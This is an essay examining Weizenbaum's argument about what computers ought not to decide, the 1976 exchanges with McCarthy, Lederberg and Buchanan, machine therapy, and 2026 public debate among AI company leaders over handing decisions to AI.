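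Weizenbaum saw no way to put a bound on the intelligence a computer could in principle attain (p. 210), and he thought it wrong to argue that something is impossible just because nobody yet knows how to do it (p. 198). He had to repeat this in *A Response to John McCarthy* (Weizenbaum, 1976). But he argued that a computer acquires its knowledge of the world differently from a human being, so its intelligence must always be alien to ours in a certain range of human affairs (p. 213).

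An alien intelligence is not necessarily worse than a human one, but Weizenbaum thought that people's shared background matters when one person passes judgment on another. A judge who has never been short of money is also somewhat alien to the people he sentences for stealing food, but like them he was once a child, has been afraid, and knows that he will die.

His best-known statement of the moral limit is on p. 227. Computers can make judicial decisions and psychiatric judgments, he writes, and may get some of them right, but always "on bases no human being should be willing to accept". He adds that the limits on their use are "ultimately statable only in terms of oughts". Elsewhere he denies that "judgment" is the proper word for a decision reached by logic alone, since such a calculation could have only one outcome (p. 44). On this definition, computers cannot judge, however well they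 perform, and the main question is why anyone should insist on judgment rather than calculation.

One of his answers depends on how capable computers are. He writes that nobody yet knows how to make a computer wise, and that for the time being people should therefore keep work that requires wisdom away from computers. This objection would no longer apply if someone built a wise computer.

The objection to the basis of the decision is supposed to hold even when the verdict is correct. Moor rejects this kind of argument. He thinks that how well a computer decides is an empirical matter, and that the basis matters only insofar as it reliably produces good results, including good justifications where people need them. People rarely look inside each other's heads before trusting each other's decisions. He also expects that a computer that outperformed people would very likely decide on a different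 basis, so demanding a human one could mean refusing the better decision.

This reply is strong when the standard is clear. If someone regularly picks winning horses, it hardly matters that he cannot explain how. Moor accepts that justifications matter more when the standard is fuzzy, as when a professor grades essays. As an example of a computer that could give justifications, he cites MYCIN, a program that advised doctors on drugs for bacterial infections. It used more than 200 rules and could explain how it reached its conclusions. In an early evaluation, experts found its recommendations acceptable in 75% of cases.

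Somebody has to say what makes a verdict better before anyone can find out whether a machine's verdicts are better. For infections, the patient's recovery settles much of the question. For prison sentences, people disagree about whether the purpose is to punish, deter or reform, and a program can only be better by one of these standards or a mixture of them. If the test is agreement with experienced judges, the program gets its authority from their judgment. A court could still be right to use the program, but a good record cannot replace judgment altogether, because people need judgment to interpret the record.

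Weizenbaum also had reasons that do not depend on the verdict. He held that people are dehumanised when others see only a part of them (p. 266), and he objected to machines that substitute for "interpersonal respect, understanding, and love" (p. 269). Replying to McCarthy, he compared computer psychotherapy with lobotomy, which also "cures" certain disorders, and asked what the patient loses by it. He wrote that a surgeon has to regard the patient as an object while cutting, but should keep the idea of a whole person somewhere in mind. He feared that patients treated by a computer would come to regard themselves as objects.

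That fear is an empirical claim and might be wrong. The idea that some acts depend on who performs them is harder to dismiss. If a manager has software write a more graceful apology than he could write himself, the person he wronged may still feel that nobody has apologised. In such cases the "ought not" applies however good the software gets. But it covers fewer cases than Weizenbaum wanted. Someone with a dangerous infection mostly wants the right antibiotic, and would be foolish to refuse it because a program had recommended it.

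### The scientists who wanted to stop the bombing

Weizenbaum took one of his main examples of missing moral judgment from the Vietnam War. *Computer Power and Human Reason*, a set of lecture slides from the University of St Andrews, outlines it. A group of scientists wanted to stop the carpet bombing of Vietnam. They felt that opposing it on moral grounds was not enough, so they suggested the widespread use of landmines instead.

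The episode was probably the work of Jason, a group of forty-odd academics, including some of the best-known physicists in America, who secretly advised the Defense Department. According to Science for the People, a movement of politically radical scientists, a 1966 Jason report outlined a system of sensors, communications links, aircraft, mines and bombs to stop soldiers and supplies from reaching South Vietnam. The Pentagon later adapted and expanded the plan.

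Anyone who opposes a bombing campaign by proposing a more effective way to achieve its aim has accepted that aim. The scientists could then argue about whether mines and sensors would stop more trucks than bombs did, but they had given up their basis for asking whether the United States should be using either. Their proposal fits Horkheimer's description of reason that only compares means. It is also a clear example of turning a conflict of values into a technical problem, in this case by people who sided with the objectors.

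The scientists had some grounds for taking part. Officials who were already bombing Vietnam would probably have ignored a moral protest, and a scientist who believed that mines would kill fewer people than bombing could think it self-indulgent to refuse to help. Weizenbaum's case would be weaker if the plan had replaced the bombing, but the plan itself included bombs, and American aircraft kept bombing for years after the report.

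### The compulsive programmer

Weizenbaum supports his claim that computers reward the wish for control mostly with a portrait of the compulsive programmer. Weizenbaum (1975), in *Science and the Compulsive Programmer*, an essay that became the fourth chapter of the book, compares a running program to a game of chess, whose rules make up a world of their own. An engineer whose device fails may never find out whether he made a mistake or whether nature forbids what he is trying to do. A programmer can invent a world in which gravity follows a different law or prices rise when goods become plentiful. If that world goes wrong, he must have made a mistake in creating it, so the computer, Weizenbaum writes, "challenges his power, not his knowledge".

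He thought this power corrupted some people. In computer centres all over the world he saw bright young men with sunken, glowing eyes who worked for twenty or thirty hours at a time and slept on cots near the machine. They planned huge systems with vague goals, such as a program that could learn any board game, and often gave up when they needed to learn something outside computing. A centre might keep such a programmer because nobody else understood his programs, as a bank might keep an employee who alone knew the combination to the safe. The programmer was briefly overjoyed when he found a deep error, but he then "improved" the program until parts of it collapsed and he had to struggle with it again.

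An ordinary professional programs to solve a problem and is satisfied when he has solved it, while the compulsive programmer programs for its own sake. He is in a way an example of instrumental reason without any ends, since he has superb technique and nothing in particular to use it for. Weizenbaum compares him to a monk who copies manuscripts beautifully but cannot read.

Weizenbaum thought the compulsive programmer most closely resembled the compulsive gambler, who wants reassurance more than winnings. He borrowed the philosopher Michael Polanyi's account of how closed systems of belief survive. Believers explain each failure using another part of the system, add special cases when they need them, and meet objections one at a time so that no rival idea can take hold. A compulsive programmer blames a technical slip when his whole approach is mistaken, much as a gambler blames an untied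 shoelace for his bad luck.

Weizenbaum's portrait of the compulsive programmer is vivid, but he offers no figures, only the assurance that anyone who has worked in a computer centre will recognise it. He concedes that not all hackers are compulsive and that many of the best systems of the day depended on their work. He also claims there is "no discontinuity" between the compulsive programmer's motives and those of modern scientists and technologists generally, which is hard to reconcile with his contrast between programmers and engineers. The comparison fits a chemist poorly, because when her reaction fails she has to deal with something she did not invent. It better fits people who plan wars or economies with a model and seldom have to face what the model leaves out. Weizenbaum warns that such abstract games may "fail catastrophically when their rules are applied in earnest".

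### The lamppost

In the same chapter Weizenbaum retells an old joke. A policeman finds a drunk on his knees under a lamppost, looking for his keys. The drunk says he lost them in the dark but is looking here because the light is better. Weizenbaum says that science proceeds in the same way and that it is "irrelevant and useless" to blame it for this. Scientists have to simplify, people can find things only where there is some light, and now and then they find a new lamp inside the circle. The size of the circle matters, and so does whether the people searching remember the darkness around it.

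Weizenbaum thought that Herbert Simon had forgotten how much the computer metaphor leaves out. To support his claim that people are simple behaving systems, Simon had cited laboratory studies of tasks such as memorising things and solving puzzles in which letters stand for digits. Weizenbaum replied that someone testing the claim for the whole man might study grief or a profound religious experience. These are hard to study in a laboratory, so Simon was unlikely to encounter the strongest potential counterexamples to his claim.

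This is a fair criticism of the evidence. But Weizenbaum also says there is "no chance whatever" that Simon or his colleagues will ever see their hypothesis refuted, which is a guess about other people's minds. Researchers can extend their methods to new subjects, and psychologists do study grief. He could still say that a questionnaire about grief captures only what a questionnaire can measure.

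The joke also helps to explain why Weizenbaum attacked the "imperialism" of instrumental reason, its extension into areas where it does not belong, and not science or reason as such. He had no quarrel with logic in a chemistry program, only with the assumption that what logic cannot handle is less real. Replying to McCarthy, he said that his main point, if he had one, was that no single way of seeing the world is enough to understand it, and he included religion and political dogma along with science and the computer metaphor. He asked McCarthy whether it was through science that he knew who his father was. Still, Weizenbaum called science a slow-acting poison in the book's introduction, which makes it easy to take him for an enemy of science.

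### Saying no

If instrumental reason cannot set its own limits, people have to set them, and Weizenbaum ended by saying where he would set them. He thought some projects, such as a proposal to connect an animal's visual system and brain to computers, ought to disgust any civilised person. He would also renounce projects with "irreversible and not entirely foreseeable side effects", and he counted automatic speech recognition among them. The education writer Stephen Downes thinks the argument gets weaker here, and quotes Weizenbaum's admission that these judgments have "no moral force except on myself".

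The admission follows from the rest of the book. Weizenbaum did not believe that people need experts to tell them what is right (p. 273), and a list of forbidden research that everyone had to apply would have been another points sheet. So he asked readers to find the courage to say no when an inner voice tells them that an act is wrong (p. 276). But he also suggested that the duty to protect life from being treated as an object is a sufficient reason and "does not even have to be spoken" (pp. 260–61). Buchanan saw this as a refusal to give reasons at all. Weizenbaum did not need to go so far. The housing officer who let the tenant stay could not give a formula for her decision, but she could discuss the funeral and the waiting list, and a colleague who disagreed could have discussed them too.

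## The dispute with AI researchers in 1976 and how the argument stands against today's systems

Buchanan was the mildest critic among the three Stanford scientists who reviewed the book in 1976. The others were John McCarthy, of the university's AI laboratory, and the geneticist Joshua Lederberg. Lederberg and Buchanan had both worked on Dendral, the chemistry program that Weizenbaum admired, so his complaint about careless programmers hardly applied to them. The reviews circulated on computer networks for months before Stanford prepared to issue them together as a memo.

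McCarthy, who called the book unreasonable in the title of his review, traced its positions to New Left politics. He also warned outsiders that a struggle over appointments and tenure at MIT lay behind it. Neither charge bears on whether the book is right. In his reply of April 1976, Weizenbaum compared the first charge to the way people had once used the word "commie" and called the second bizarre.

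McCarthy also read Weizenbaum as saying that computers could never reason as powerfully as people, and that researchers should give up on any problem they had not solved in twenty years. Weizenbaum pointed to pages where he had written the opposite. He added that he was attacking "the dogmatic coupling of reason to power", and that technological enthusiasts could not imagine discussing reason without also discussing power. McCarthy wanted to know how much a machine could do, but Weizenbaum doubted that this was the right measure of reason.

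McCarthy and Weizenbaum engaged each other more directly over science. McCarthy read the book as claiming that science had given people a wrong view of life, and he challenged Weizenbaum to name another way to knowledge. Weizenbaum replied that any system of thought impoverishes people's view of the world once they take it as the only legitimate one. He asked McCarthy how many of the important actions in his life had rested on knowledge he had checked against science.

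Probably very few did, but McCarthy had an easy answer. A man who knows who his father is relies on resemblance and what his family tells him, and a blood test could prove him wrong. He didn't need a laboratory to know it, but that doesn't obviously make it a different kind of knowledge. A better example for Weizenbaum would have been a man who knows he owes his brother an apology, since no test could settle that.

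The sentence that most alarmed McCarthy comes near the end of the book, where Weizenbaum claims that people with a firm sense of who they are don't need to ask how to act. It alarmed him because he thought only a priesthood could apply it to particular cases. Weizenbaum replied that he had meant the opposite, that people need no priesthood to tell them what to do. This is a convincing reading of the sentence, but it doesn't remove the danger, because a person can consult his conscience and still do harm, as many inquisitors did. Buchanan put the worry more calmly, saying that we don't know what another person's conscience tells him, so we are not necessarily safer because he has consulted it.

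McCarthy also objected that Weizenbaum thought it immoral to adopt certain hypotheses even provisionally. He saw moralists pressing scientists to fit their theories to a creed, as they had in Darwin's time. Weizenbaum replied that he found some of his colleagues' views dangerous, but that people should discuss such views rather than suppress them, and that his book contributed to the discussion. This answers the charge about ideas but not about experiments, some of which Weizenbaum did want scientists to give up.

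*Physics Today* printed a version of McCarthy's review in January 1977, and the physicist Greenberger (1977) protested in *Book-review complaint* that the editors had let "the wolf tend the sheep". He also thought AI researchers had made their position impossible to refute. They began by denying that people have any qualities a computer cannot model, so whenever someone named such a quality, they could reply that it did not exist. This criticism fits some of the rhetoric but fits the research less well, because predictions that a program will translate Russian or beat chess masters can turn out wrong, and in the 1950s and 1960s they often did.

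Buchanan raised two difficulties that McCarthy had missed. First, Weizenbaum held that treating someone as less than a whole person dehumanises him, but an election depends on officials who treat voters as anonymous and count each ballot the same. Second, if scientists had to renounce every project with irreversible and partly unforeseeable side effects, they would have to abandon most research on energy, transport and communication. Weizenbaum had partly dealt with the first difficulty in his reply to McCarthy, where he accepted that people in many jobs need some clinical distance, but he never dealt with the second. That September, Weizenbaum (1976) wrote to Buchanan that he found the review too deep to answer without considerable thought and that he would not have time.

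### Lederberg's objections

Weizenbaum had also written a reply to Lederberg's review, but he withdrew the reply from the memo because Lederberg had since revised the review, partly, Weizenbaum believed, in response to his comments. Lederberg (1976) told Buchanan that he had changed one sentence after Weizenbaum pointed out an unintended meaning. It was probably the sentence in which he wrote that "those who deify the machines deserve the human sacrifices" that might follow. In what appears to be the revised version, Lederberg warned instead that people who give up responsibility for moral decisions, whether to machines or to "super-human abstractions", could bring about another holocaust.

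Lederberg's (1976) main complaint was that Weizenbaum's particular policy concerns were difficult to discuss with him because he "categorically rejects" instrumental reason in human affairs. Any policy discussion involves asking what a measure would achieve and what its drawbacks would be, and someone who refuses to ask this can only state his conclusion.

Weizenbaum told McCarthy that people should understand the costs of their commitment to technology and look for ways to reduce those they "deem too high". This is ordinary means-end reasoning, and the objection would have been fatal if he had refused to engage in it. McCarthy wanted people to discuss new applications in terms of costs and benefits, not obscenity. The remaining dispute is over what may count as a cost. If a town wanted to replace the volunteers who visit housebound people with a daily automated phone call, everyone could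 agree to compare costs and still disagree about whether the loss of a visitor counts if the residents are just as healthy. Weizenbaum can take part in that discussion. Lederberg has a point about the passages where Weizenbaum declines to give reasons, because those do end the discussion.

Lederberg also thought Weizenbaum was confused about tyranny. Weizenbaum feared that successful imitations of human intelligence would justify treating people as mere machines, a fear Lederberg attributed to Weizenbaum's experience of Nazi Germany. Lederberg argued that the most savage tyrannies in history, including Nazism, were based on the belief that one people or creed had more than its share of a special life force, not on the idea that people are machines. He thought that those who study the mechanisms of life are too awed by their complexity, and too busy, to fight holy wars.

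Lederberg is right about the doctrine. People can commit mass murder without a computer metaphor, and a theory that made the metaphor the main cause of cruelty would be false. But a regime with mystical aims still needs people to run its railways, and they need only ask whether the trains are on time. Horkheimer had understood the danger this way, as reason that serves any end. Lederberg comes close to this view in his next paragraph, where he says that history is less reassuring about increases of power "in the hands of irrational man". His remark about busy scientists is weaker, because Weizenbaum's main examples were the planners and physicists of the Vietnam War.

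Lederberg's last objection came from his own field. He accused Weizenbaum of "out-and-out obscurantism" for treating the brain as fundamentally incomprehensible. Biologists had once said that nobody could explain in chemical terms how cells reproduce, and Lederberg thought this belief was largely to blame for the long delay in understanding DNA, which then turned out to be remarkably simple. This example does not show that every mystery can be solved, but it does show that a false claim of impossibility can delay research. In his reply to McCarthy, Weizenbaum said he had set no limit on the intelligence of computers, but he did not say the same about human understanding of the brain, so the reply helps him only a little here.

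Even so, Lederberg agreed that compassion and judgment depend on knowledge that people acquire only through a lifetime of being human, or "in a word, of having shared love". He thought it unlikely and undesirable that machines would ever have this knowledge, and concluded that many areas of life would remain uniquely human. But he added a condition that Weizenbaum had not. He wanted the people we trust with moral leadership to have to qualify on the same grounds, so being human would not be enough.

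### Machines as therapists

McCarthy and Weizenbaum agreed that people sometimes need psychotherapy. McCarthy saw nothing wrong with getting it from a machine if the machine cured them. Weizenbaum compared machine therapy to lobotomy and feared that patients would learn to regard themselves as objects. He expected it to harm even people who never used it, because it would promote an image of human beings that would be "prohibitively costly to human culture". He also could not see how it would cure anyone in a reasonable sense of the word.

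This last step weakens his case. If a woman's panic attacks stop and she goes back to work, most people would say the treatment worked, whatever she now believes about human nature. Weizenbaum could still argue that the harm to her outweighed the benefit. By denying that it is a cure, he makes his claim true by definition and no longer has to show that anyone was harmed.

Lederberg asked more useful questions in a paragraph that does not appear in the version he sent to McCarthy. He asked whether ELIZA's users were really confused, or whether many of them got something out of the exchange while knowing that they were at best talking to themselves. He also asked whether anyone could show by experiment that such a program helps patients at a reasonable price. He was sceptical but would not treat his scepticism as proof. He thought patients do most of the work in therapy anyway, so a program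 might help them understand themselves much as a book does.

The answer to his first question seems to be that many users are not confused. Weizenbaum's secretary knew how simple the program was. The New Republic's *The Inventor of the Chatbot Tried to Warn Us About A.I.* recalls that when OpenAI gave ChatGPT a voice, the company's head of safety wrote that she had just had a "quite emotional, personal conversation" with it about stress. She presumably knew as well as anyone what she was talking to. This counts against the idea that people confide in machines because they have been fooled, and it means that explaining how the machines work will not stop them.

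A clinical trial can answer the second question. Researchers give a chatbot to some patients and not to others, then compare their scores on symptom questionnaires. But a questionnaire about how well a patient has slept, or how often she has felt hopeless, does not measure whether she has come to see herself as an object. Lower scores would therefore support McCarthy without addressing Weizenbaum's main fear. If the other patients are only on a waiting list, the trial also cannot show whether the chatbot does better than a therapist, or than the book Lederberg had in mind.

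To test Weizenbaum's fear, researchers would have to ask patients how they see themselves and other people, and keep asking long after treatment ends. They would also need a comparison group with human therapists, some of whom hand out worksheets and may encourage a similar self-image. Kim and McGill found that reading about a virtual therapist slightly lowered people's view of human beings, which is suggestive, but the participants did not use one. A trial of individual patients also could not measure the harm to human culture, since the comparison group lives in the same culture.

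### From 1983 to the argument of November 2026

In 1983 Weizenbaum reviewed *The Fifth Generation* in The New York Review of Books. The book was by Edward Feigenbaum, another of Dendral's creators, and the science writer Pamela McCorduck. They had expected American intellectuals to be eager to shape the new technology so that it would serve "the best human ends it possibly can", and complained that most of them lived in a dream world. Here they took the technology as given and considered only which good ends it could serve, whereas Weizenbaum wanted people to settle on the ends before deciding whether they needed the technology. The three then exchanged bad-tempered letters, although Weizenbaum insisted that he and Feigenbaum had been friends for more than twenty years.

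By November 2026 the heads of the largest AI companies were arguing in public about whether people should hand decisions over to superintelligent AI, meaning systems far more intelligent than any human. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported a consensus among some employees of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to such systems. Proponents argue that refusing becomes irrational or even unethical once an AI can demonstrably prevent disasters or cure diseases better than any person. They compare this to self-driving cars, which they say people should prefer once statistics show that the cars are safer. Moor made much the same argument in 1979.

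The evidence about employees comes from unnamed people familiar with internal discussions, but Mills could quote public statements by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In February Amodei said that people would really want to turn decisions over to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases". He also said that in many cases people would want to stay in charge even if they decided worse. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI", and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he wanted people to have agency over the future. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that Altman called a gradual handover a "terrible idea".

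Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He wrote that AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes, and compared the question to old arguments about autocracy, where faster decisions would not justify giving up self-determination. He opposes letting AI govern society but often favours letting it complete a task such as designing a cancer drug. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, also quotes his complaint that rivals repeat slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products". Axios stood by its original report.

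Amodei, Altman and Wang all say that people should govern themselves. Amodei gives a reason that Weizenbaum would have recognised: society should never sacrifice legitimacy "at the altar of efficiency or security". This is a claim about ends, so no evidence about how well a system performs could refute it.

The distinction between governing and completing tasks is hard to apply, because a city can hand over part of its government one task at a time. Suppose a city uses a program to assign children to schools. Each assignment is a task with a beginning and an end, and the program does it faster and with fewer complaints than the old office did. But someone, or some training process, has set how much living near a school counts relative to having a sister there. Over ten years that weighting helps determine which neighbourhoods mix, and the council may never have voted on it.

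Weizenbaum had described something like this in 1972, when he wrote about systems without authors. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro quotes, fears that within five to twenty years people "will just have no idea what is happening anymore" in finance, politics or science.

Buchanan's remedy in 1976 was a competent manager who understands the basis for a program's decisions and is able and willing to override them. He also thought a program would be less dangerous if it could show its reasoning and answer questions about its assumptions. This is still good advice when the system is about as capable as its supervisor, but it is harder to follow when the system is much better. Overriding it will then usually make results worse by the measure everyone has agreed on, and after a few embarrassing mistakes the supervisor will probably stop. He can keep real control only if his employers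 accept some worse results. Amodei concedes this trade-off in his remark about staying in charge, but the slogans about human control that he criticises omit it.

### Which doubts have dated

Several of the technical doubts in the 1976 dispute are now out of date. Lederberg noted that Weizenbaum warned against speech recognition while denying that it was feasible, and people now hold spoken conversations with ChatGPT. Lederberg also read him as predicting that no computer would ever emulate human creative imagination to any significant degree. If that was his view, it no longer holds. Wang was writing after Anthropic's breakthrough on what Mills calls a "Holy Grail" mathematics problem.

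Weizenbaum trusted programs like Dendral because they rested on strong theories of their subject. He expected much less from programs without such theories, and this doubt has also dated. Lederberg agreed about Dendral but thought that some problems would need programs that grow beyond what their programmers wrote. He said such a program would be "another experiment, to be validated only by experience", and that nobody should trust it merely because its designers were clever. His description fits today's language models better than anything in Weizenbaum's book. Their builders did not first work out a theory of language or mathematics. Weizenbaum was still right that a user who disagrees with such a system has no explicit theory to check.

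Better machines do not refute Weizenbaum's claims about what computers ought not to do, except where he based them on what computers could not do. A recording of a good actor has long been able to read a bedtime story better than most fathers, but few people conclude that fathers should stop, because the quality of the reading was never the whole point. If Weizenbaum was right that some tasks call for respect or love between people, he is still right when machines perform those tasks well, though his view becomes harder to act on. Refusing a useless machine therapist does no harm, but refusing one that works may do great harm when the nearest human therapist has a six-month waiting list.

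McCarthy's position has also become dated. He thought it pointless to trouble the public with questions such as whether computer programs should do psychiatry before anyone had built the machines, and invited his readers to imagine the presidential candidates of 1976 debating the matter. In November 2026 Wes Moore, the governor of Maryland and a possible candidate for 2028, told an Axios interviewer that God had given dominion over the Earth to humanity, "not to robots, not to agents".
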